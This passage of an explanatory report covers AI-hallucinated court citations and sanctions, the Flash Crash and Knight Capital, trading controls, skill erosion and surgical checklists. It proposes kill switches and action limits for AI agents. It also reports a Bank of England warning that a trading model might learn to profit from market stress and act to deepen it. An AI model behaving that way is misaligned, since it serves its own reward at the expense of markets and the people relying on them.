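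In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of AI hallucinations and fake citations reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The problem has also spread from legal argument to evidence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case. He asked it for a victim's statement that would win the longest sentence and make the judge weep. Such a statement is harder to check than an invented precedent because no database can show whether the words are the witness's own.

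### Sanctions, and judges' own mistakes

American courts have punished similar errors very differently, often depending on what the lawyer did next.

| Case | Conduct the court criticised | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Found the error before a hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported | $110,204 |
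| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York, 2026 | Filed more fake citations after the court had questioned the first ones | Client lost the case by default; $38,878 in fees and costs against the lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, federal appeal court, 2026 | Was not forthcoming when questioned | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeal court, 2026 | Corrected the errors without disclosing that AI had caused them | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

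In *Flycatcher*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts that the lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court entered a default judgment against his client, who was much less likely than he was to spot a fake case.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after the parties' lawyers noticed errors, including false quotations. In letters that a Senate committee chairman released that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against his office's policy, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Wingate then changed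 his office's procedure to require a second review of every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached, whereas lawyers who file fake cases are usually penalized personally.

### The rules that followed

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty to the court, to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand the limits of the tools they use and check the output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. Managers in law firms should set clear policies. The opinion is advisory, since the states make the binding rules for lawyers. It also leaves individual lawyers to make the hardest judgement, how much checking a tool needs, and a lawyer who trusts the tool too much will underestimate this.

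In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar rule but declined to adopt it. UNC Law Library describes a newer state rule under which filings must include verification that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The state rule seems more useful, because a judge can't tell from a statement that a lawyer used AI whether the brief is right, and almost every lawyer will have to make such a statement as AI features spread through ordinary software.

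In July 2025, American federal courts received interim guidance that allows judges and staff to use AI but tells them to verify the results and warns against delegating decisions to it. English judges have had guidance on AI since December 2023. According to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed that witnesses declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the content of their statements.

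Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses AI output that a party offers as evidence, so it does not cover invented citations. American courts already test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702, but *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that this test does not clearly apply if a technician who merely "pressed the button" presents a face-recognition match. The proposed rule would require the party offering such output to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were reliably applied.

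After public comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the opposing party. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that unexplained AI evidence was already reaching criminal trials. Others saw no problem to solve yet, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the ABA called the rule redundant.

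The rule is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee responsible for all federal court rules sent it back for further study in June 2026. The advisory committee planned a conference on it for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

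Even then, it might not apply to another case like Horizon. The first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which many commenters thought too broad. The redraft covers only AI, defined as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that adds up a branch's transactions incorrectly arguably does none of these, and a witness who reads out the total may not be giving the kind of evidence that Rule 702 covers.

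### A duty on the lawyer or a change to the system

The argument for holding the individual lawyer responsible is strong. The lawyer signs the document, charges for the work and can easily check whether a case exists. Courts also don't control how AI companies build their products. If lawyers could blame the software, the client and the judge would have to do the checking that the client had paid for. A personal duty also covers every tool, including those regulators don't know about.

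The argument against relying on that duty is that lawyers, like pilots, can become complacent about a machine that is usually right. After the 737 MAX crashes, the clearest fix was to the aircraft's software. *Mata* was front-page news in 2023, yet American cases of lawyers filing invented citations multiplied over the next three years. AI use also grew enormously, so the increase doesn't show that sanctions deterred no one, but they plainly did not solve the problem. They also do little about people without lawyers, who make up most of the American entries and have no professional licence to lose.

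The lawyers in these cases also tend to work alone or in small practices. Stanford CIS examined 114 cases and found that about half of the firms involved were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. That may partly reflect who handles this kind of litigation, but such firms rarely have a librarian or junior colleague to check a brief. A solo lawyer who is told to be more careful still has no one else to check the work. In England, the High Court concluded in June 2025 that guidance alone was not enough and called on the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures.

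Courts could themselves check every citation against a database when someone files a document. This would protect people without lawyers too, and would have caught the 14 invented cases in *Flycatcher* before the judge read them. Charlotin has built such a checker, so he knows the idea unusually well but also has a commercial interest in it. Software can establish whether a case exists much more reliably than whether it supports the argument. Lawyers might also check less if the court did it for them, so the filing system should state that it has not assessed what the cases mean.

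In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been more candid. Such leniency resembles aviation's just culture, but it usually becomes available only after someone else has found the error. A lawyer who catches a fake citation before filing has no reason to tell anybody, so firms and courts learn little from near misses.

The case for changing the system is much stronger for Horizon. Prosecutors already had a personal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the defendants had every reason to check the output but could not. Separating the prosecutor from the supposed victim and giving the defence access to fault records would have done more than another warning about computers.

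### Whether junior lawyers are losing skills

There is very little measured evidence on this. TRT Haber reports that Lord Sales, a senior British judge, has said the greater long-term danger is that people will lose the ability to recognise a machine's mistakes. That fear is reasonable, but it is an opinion. Counts of invented citations cannot confirm it, because a lawyer who doesn't look up a case may still be able to.

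Experiments with law students have mostly measured how well they work with AI rather than what they learn from using it. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned students to do legal tasks with a specialist research tool, with a general reasoning model or without AI. Both kinds of AI made the students substantially more productive, but the trial did not test what they had learned or could later do without the tools. The closest evidence on learning still comes from outside law, as in the Anthropic trial with software engineers.

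The skill most at risk is probably judging whether a real case supports the argument built on it. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a warning that the risks of AI in litigation now extend beyond invented material. If better tools produce fewer fake cases but more subtle misreadings, checkers will need more legal skill, which junior lawyers have traditionally acquired by reading cases and summarising them for someone senior. A law firm could measure how AI affects this skill by randomly assigning trainees to learn research with or without AI for several months, then asking both groups to check, without AI, a brief that misuses real cases.

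## The 2010 Flash Crash, Knight Capital and controls on automated trading

Lawyers and judges usually have time to check a computer's output, but automated trading can do serious damage before anyone understands what is wrong. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices plunged and largely recovered within half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital traded billions of dollars of shares by mistake in 45 minutes. Regulators and exchanges responded mainly with automatic controls, which Bainbridge had recommended for failures too fast for people to handle.

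### How the Flash Crash unfolded

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staff published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), but the commissions took no position on it.

Prices were already falling that afternoon because of fears about European government debt. The sharpest trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Its *liquidity*, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much, was shrinking. Standing orders to buy had dropped from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

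At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the value of shares it owned. The report does not name the seller, but according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The seller used an algorithm that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the group had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

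High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the first contracts and soon began selling them. With few other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling algorithm responded to rising volume by selling faster, even though much of that volume now came from traders who did not want to keep what they bought.

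By 2:45:28 p.m. the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and standing orders to buy were down to about $58 million. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers began to return, and the price soon started to recover.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares to profit from the difference. Many market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programs that paused automatically after large price moves. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Many firms withdrew, while some switched to manual trading but could cover only some securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

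Some sell orders could then be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers had entered to satisfy a duty to quote continuously. A few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

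Automatic pauses helped in the futures market during the Flash Crash because the exchange stopped buyers and sellers together. They did harm in the stock market, where market makers paused separately, which removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving.

### The dispute over the cause

In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" for the volatility on the day of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues that cites the survey, used detailed trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash. They had traded much as they did on the previous three days. They could still have made the crash worse, because trading that suits a busy market can deepen a fall when other buyers have left.

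The large sale does not fully explain the crash. By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by investors other than short-term traders. It sold most of the remaining 40,000 or so while prices were recovering. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that orders had grown more one-sided for hours before the crash, which made market makers likely to withdraw.

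Reports also disagreed about whether futures or share trading was to blame. Four days after the crash, CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, published *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), which presented futures trading as orderly and share trading as the problem. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) took a surge in futures volume as a sign that futures had driven shares down. That surge came between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m., when futures had nearly reached their low, so it is weak evidence of which market fell first.

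In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of *spoofing*, or placing orders he meant to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. He pleaded guilty the following year. The authorities said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May, but he had switched off his main spoofing program shortly before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later concluded from detailed market data that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' original explanation fitted the data.

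When the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, *Crash Cart*, 2010). That still seems right, and it is a reason to prefer controls that work whatever starts a fall, such as a trading halt, over a ban on one kind of trader.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. It used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, traces the failure back nine years to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded, and did not check whether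 Power Peg still worked.

In 2012 Knight wrote new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The software reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new software to one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a second person to check.

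From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working count, the server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

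Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when volume was high. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, and Power Peg then ran on those as well.

Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, over 45 minutes. It realised part of that loss later, when it disposed of the shares, so the growth of its positions shows more directly why human monitoring was too slow. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning them, so its unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. The account where they accumulated had a $2 million limit, which the router would have broken within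 the first second at that pace, but nothing connected the limit to the flow of orders.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. After the 2012 error, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight merged with another trading firm in 2013.

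### Controls before an order reaches the market

Knight was already subject to the rule most relevant to its failure, the Market Access Rule. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires a broker's systems to check each order before sending it to the market. They must block orders that have an unreasonable price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

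In its reviews, Knight confirmed that its existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The certificate its chief executive signed mistakenly mentioned only "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A simple count would have exposed the problem without identifying Power Peg, because far more orders were going out than customers had requested. The $12 million penalty was the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

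The next line of defence is a *kill switch*, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, either automatically or when someone presses a button. It does not undo completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. Someone also needs the authority to use it before the cause of a malfunction is known. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

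European Union rules in force since January 2018 require firms to have a kill switch and to test trading algorithms before use. A firm first runs the algorithm outside the live market and checks that it works with the exchange's systems, then releases it with limits on, for example, the number of securities traded and the value of orders. Each year the firm must review its systems and test whether they can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Its live monitoring must generate alerts within five seconds. A firm losing money at Knight's average rate could lose about $850,000 in that time, so the rules also require automatic limits.

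The SEC's Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and other central systems to test their capacity, maintain backup arrangements and report significant failures. In January 2023, a manual error involving the New York Stock Exchange's backup system still led the exchange to skip its opening auctions in more than 2,800 securities and later cancel thousands of trades. The regulation does not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

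An error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 tested the bank's pre-trade limits. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed that figure into the quantity field and created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that split it into smaller orders and sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all at once.

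British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, and Germany's BaFin fined another part of the group almost €13 million. Citigroup's controls prevented a much worse outcome, but they did not reject an order that nobody could sensibly have intended, because the bank had no limit that would block the whole basket. The 711 warnings did little because, like Knight's 97 emails, they left the decision to a person who was not reading them.

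### Trading halts and price bands

Within weeks of the Flash Crash, exchanges and FINRA proposed the first controls on individual shares, a five-minute pause in trading, according to the SEC chair's testimony that May. From June 2010, a price change of 10% within five minutes paused trading in an S&P 500 share across all American exchanges. But a pause could start only after a bad trade had happened.

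In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, known as *limit up-limit down*. Software calculates a reference price for each stock from trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, typically 5% either side for large companies and wider for others. No trade may take place outside the band. If a stock's quoted price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes and then reopens through an auction. Separate market-wide halts apply when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

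The bands performed badly on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off a worldwide fall in share prices. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that E-Mini futures had reached their 5% limit for the session before American share trading opened. The worst problems were in exchange-traded products, funds that trade like shares and should cost about as much as the assets they hold. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports more than 1,000 trading halts in 327 of these products.

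The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC, in its analysis, blamed opening procedures and trading rules for worsening the turmoil. Some securities opened at abnormal prices, which then became the centre of their price bands. Auction rules also limited how far a price could move when trading reopened, so a fund could reopen too cheaply, rise to the top of its band and trigger another halt. Traders who would normally have bought the fund and sold its holdings could not count on doing both. NYSE acknowledged in *Strengthening U.S. equity* that the episode showed a need for improvements, and exchanges later changed how they set reference prices and reopened trading.

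Other evidence on halts is mixed. The American market-wide halt operated four times in March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. An industry working group found that it had worked as intended, although nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it. China introduced a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016 and suspended it four days later, after it had twice ended trading early. Its thresholds of 5% and 7% were close together, so investors had reason to sell quickly once the first was reached. A halt can therefore speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. It also responds to prices rather than a firm's losses, so it cannot replace limits at the firm.

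### The accountants who lost their software

When an automated system is stopped, people have to do its work. On 6 May 2010, some traders could do only part of that work because of the volume. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a slower case, that of the accountants Lenharo described, in which volume was not the main problem. An earlier version of the study, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), says the accountants had used the software for over a decade, but the fuller 2023 account gives seven years.

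The firm, in northern Europe, kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants had to work out how much value each asset lost every year, and tax rules often required a different figure from the ordinary accounts. From 2008 the software calculated both figures, tracked the gap between them and filled in the tax report. It was very reliable, and the accountants stopped checking its reports. One copied its suggested answers when the tax agency asked questions. They rarely used a function that explained how the software had reached its figures.

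In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify its technology. The one employee responsible for keeping the team's knowledge current left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences, because the accountants had not realised that the old software did this for them. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker. By mid-2017, after compulsory training, private study and practice on example cases, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

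The study draws on 25 interviews at three organisations, mostly at the accounting firm, and no one had tested the accountants before 2008, so it cannot measure how much skill they lost. Two of them joined at about the time the software arrived and never gained deep knowledge of the task, so "never-skilling" describes them better than "deskilling". But the errors reached clients and the tax agency, which makes the study stronger evidence than a survey of people's worries. The accountants could review the basis for the software's figures but seldom had a reason to, which raises doubts about rules that treat an available explanation as a safeguard, as the American exemption for medical software does.

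### When many firms use similar models

A pre-trade limit can stop one firm's mistake but not a market fall in which hundreds of firms each place reasonable orders in the same direction. Something like this happened before modern AI, in August 2007, when several hedge funds using similar computer models to trade shares lost heavily within days, apparently because one or more of them had to sell.

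The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned in April 2025 that AI could make such episodes more likely. If many firms rely on the same few models or sources of data, they may misjudge a risk in the same way, take similar positions and all sell when conditions change. The committee also said a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to increase that stress.

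The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had reached a similar view in November 2024. It listed correlated behaviour among the main AI-related vulnerabilities, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and weak control of models and data. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and struggled to get comparable data. A regulator cannot tell how many firms might act alike if it does not know which models they use and for what decisions.

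The concern is plausible, but so far it rests more on reasoning than on observed market failures. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of their uses of it involved fully autonomous decisions. Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, found in a 2025 experiment that language models generally copied other traders less than people did. This is more reassuring about imitation than about shared errors, since two copies of one model can make the same mistake without either following the other.

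Model risk management, the banking term for checks on each firm's models, can miss this problem because every model may look sound by itself. Regulators could instead run many firms' systems through the same simulated crisis and compare their responses. If most of them would sell the same assets within minutes, a market-wide halt would be more useful than tighter limits at any one firm.

### Which controls suit AI agents elsewhere

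An AI agent takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little or no human approval of each step. Trading firms have long supervised software that acts this way, and some of their controls do not depend on an exchange.

| Control in trading | Possible equivalent for an AI agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, size and total exposure | Maximum doses, payments or deletions, enforced by separate software | A harmful action can be small and look ordinary |
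| Comparing orders sent with orders received | Comparing the agent's actions with the tasks people gave it | One task may properly need many actions |
| Release in stages | Starting with a few patients, cases or accounts | A small trial may not reveal rare failures |
| Kill switch | Removing the agent's access and cancelling its pending actions | Someone must finish the interrupted work |
| Exchange-wide halt | No close equivalent | Actions do not pass through a common venue |
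| Cancelling erroneous trades | Restoring a file or withdrawing a court document | Nobody can withdraw an injected drug or return time spent in jail |

Limits applied before an action are the most promising control to transfer from finance, and they matter more in other fields because later correction is often impossible. A hospital's pump can block any dose an agent requests above a safe maximum. The pump should enforce the limit itself, since an agent that miscalculates a dose may also misjudge whether it is safe. Such limits stop only the crudest errors. They would have caught Power Peg, which sent far too many orders, but not a normal dose of the wrong drug or a single invented precedent. Hospitals and courts still need someone to check that the drug is right and the precedent is real.

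Central trading halts are practical because orders for American shares pass through a limited number of regulated venues, which can all stop at once, and because most investors can wait five minutes. Few other fields have these features. An AI agent in a hospital may act through patient records, email and a pharmacy system that have different owners, and the patient's illness continues during a halt. A court can postpone a hearing, but a defendant may spend the delay in jail.

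The company that supplies a model could cut off all its customers at once, which is the closest equivalent to a central halt. That could contain a dangerous fault, but many services might also disappear just when people needed them, much as market makers withdrew on 6 May. A hospital that depends on an agent should therefore practise working without it, at a realistic workload and with the staff who would be on duty. An afternoon's drill could reveal what the accounting firm learned from its clients and the tax agency months after it removed the software.

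## Checklists and team training, from the cockpit to the operating theatre

A team that has to work without a machine at short notice must be able to divide the work and speak up when something looks wrong. Airlines have trained crews to do this since about 1980, and hospitals have copied that training along with the checklists that pilots read aloud. Studies of the results disagree widely. Deaths after surgery nearly halved in the best-known study but barely changed in one of the largest.

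### How airlines came to train crews as teams

In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people in the deadliest aviation accident, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare wants to fly as high as the aviation industry. Can it?* One captain had begun his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was still on the runway, but the captain dismissed the question and the engineer did not press it. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear fault. His crew knew the fuel was low and mentioned it, but never told him plainly that they had to land. In both accidents the aircraft could still fly safely, and someone in the cockpit had noticed the danger.

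In June 1979 NASA, the American space agency, which also researches aviation, held a workshop for airlines on accidents like these. Its researchers had found that in many crashes the crew handled the aircraft competently but communicated, led or made decisions badly. The training that followed became known as *crew resource management* (CRM), where "resources" means everything a crew can draw on, including one another. United began the first full programme in 1981.

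The review *Aviation and healthcare* lists five elements of crew resource management (CRM): cooperation, leadership, decision-making, managing workload, and situational awareness (knowing what the aircraft is doing and what is likely to happen next). Airlines make these routine by having the captain brief the crew before departure, one pilot fly while the other monitors, and both repeat important instructions back to each other. Junior pilots learn to state a concern and propose an action instead of hinting. Under the *two-challenge rule*, a crew member who has challenged a colleague twice without a proper response may overrule them. Crews rehearse all this in simulators and discuss it afterwards. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* describes six generations of CRM, the latest of which train crews to anticipate threats and manage errors.

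The evidence that crew resource management (CRM) prevents accidents is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found that crews liked the training and generally worked together better in simulators, but they could not establish that it had reduced accidents. Airlines had taught CRM for decades when the crew of Air France 447 failed to work out together what their aircraft was doing.

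Checklists are older than team training. In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because its crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. Pilots then wrote short lists of the steps easiest to forget.

### The move into hospitals

Anaesthetists were among the first doctors to adopt CRM. Around 1990 David Gaba and colleagues in California began training them for emergencies in a simulated operating theatre.

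The surgical checklist came later. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a list of 19 items that the team goes through aloud at three points:

- Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation, the site, any allergies and the risk of heavy bleeding.
- Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role and the team discusses what might go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if the operation requires them.
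- Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse checks the count of needles and sponges and the label on any specimen.

Merry and Mitchell (2016) call the checklist both a memory aid and a tool to improve teamwork. Macrae and Stewart see a problem with the second purpose, because hospitals often hope that a checklist will create a team, whereas airlines build cohesive crews through training and standard procedures before giving them one.

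Intensive care units used a checklist for a narrower task, preventing bloodstream infections from central venous catheters. Doctors insert these tubes into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along them. From 2004, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues worked with units across Michigan on five steps: washing hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin if possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. The units also put all the supplies on one cart, received regular reports of their infection rates, and gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

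### Five studies and their results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the WHO checklist. The hospitals ranged from a university centre in Seattle to a rural hospital in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records to make the same comparison for 101 hospitals in Ontario, which required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

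*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) studied American veterans' hospitals. Surgical teams had a day of training based on crew resource management (CRM), followed by a year of coaching, and used checklists to run briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Because the programme reached hospitals at different times, the researchers could compare those that had trained with those that had not yet.

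Pronovost and colleagues published the Michigan results in 2006. An English programme, *Matching Michigan*, introduced similar measures to groups of intensive care units at staggered dates (Bion and colleagues, 2013).

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight countries | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | Deaths 1.5% to 0.8%; complications 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach, Ontario | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after | Deaths 0.71% to 0.65%; complications 3.86% to 3.82%; neither change significant |
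| Neily, US veterans' hospitals | 74 hospitals with training, 34 without | Annual death rate down 18% with training, 7% without |
| Pronovost, Michigan | 103 intensive care units over 18 months | Mean infections per 1,000 catheter-days 7.7 to 1.4 |
| Bion, England | About 200 adult and paediatric units over 20 months | Adult units: 3.7 to 1.5, with no faster fall after training |

### Why the results differed

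The eight-hospital result is striking but rests on few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. The checklist's individual steps also seem unlikely to explain all of the halving in mortality, since the share of patients who received all six safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked rose only from 34% to 57%. Better teamwork may account for some of the rest, but the researchers could not measure it. Staff may also have taken more care because they were in a study, although the results held whether or not an observer was in the room. The study had no comparison hospitals, so nobody can rule out that other improvements happened at the same time.

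Some hospitals had more to gain from a checklist than others. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in rich countries, though the second fall could be due to chance. Before the study, none of the eight held formal team briefings, and only two routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud. In Ontario, about 60% of procedures were day cases and a fifth were eye operations, so few patients would have died with or without a checklist.

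The Ontario results leave open the possibility that checklists could save lives. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which excludes a halving but is compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth. If the small observed fall was real and the checklist caused it, a few minutes' conversation per operation prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

Hospitals that choose to adopt a checklist may also use it differently from those that have to. Each of the eight hospitals had management support and a local investigator leading the work. In a later voluntary programme in South Carolina (Haynes and colleagues, 2017), deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed it, but not at the other 44. However, hospitals that complete a voluntary programme are probably better run than average and might have improved anyway. A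 Norwegian trial (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) largely avoids this problem because it randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals started using the list. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, while the fall in deaths was not significant overall. This is good evidence that the checklist can help when teams really use it.

Official records are a poor guide to whether surgical teams carry out their checklists. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in 2013, though most of the operations in the Ontario study took place more than two years earlier. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children at an American hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision checklist every time. The teams carried out an average of 4 of its 13 items, and none completed all of them.

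Background trends matter most in the catheter studies. In England, infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel with those they caught there, and better catheter care inside the units could not have reduced the earlier infections. English hospitals had been under government pressure for years to cut bloodstream infections, and the programme apparently began when infections were already falling. Michigan had no comparison group, so a background trend may also explain part of its much steeper fall. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed some of the English units, found that staff took blood samples and counted infections in different ways, which makes differences between units, and between the two programmes, harder to interpret.

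The comparison group in the veterans' study lowered the estimated benefit of training. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals, but the improvement was about 12% relative to hospitals without training. Even that may be too high, because the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate and had more room to improve. But deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, as one would expect if the training worked.

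The evidence therefore supports training teams and giving them a checklist more strongly than requiring the checklist alone. Urbach and colleagues similarly observed that only studies that included team training or a broader set of checklists had matched the eight-hospital result. The strength of the evidence for CRM varies across medicine. *Crew resource management in the ICU*, a 2012 review whose lead investigator was a surgeon and former air force pilot, favoured the training for intensive care but called evidence on patients' outcomes "still scarce".

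### The case against copying aviation

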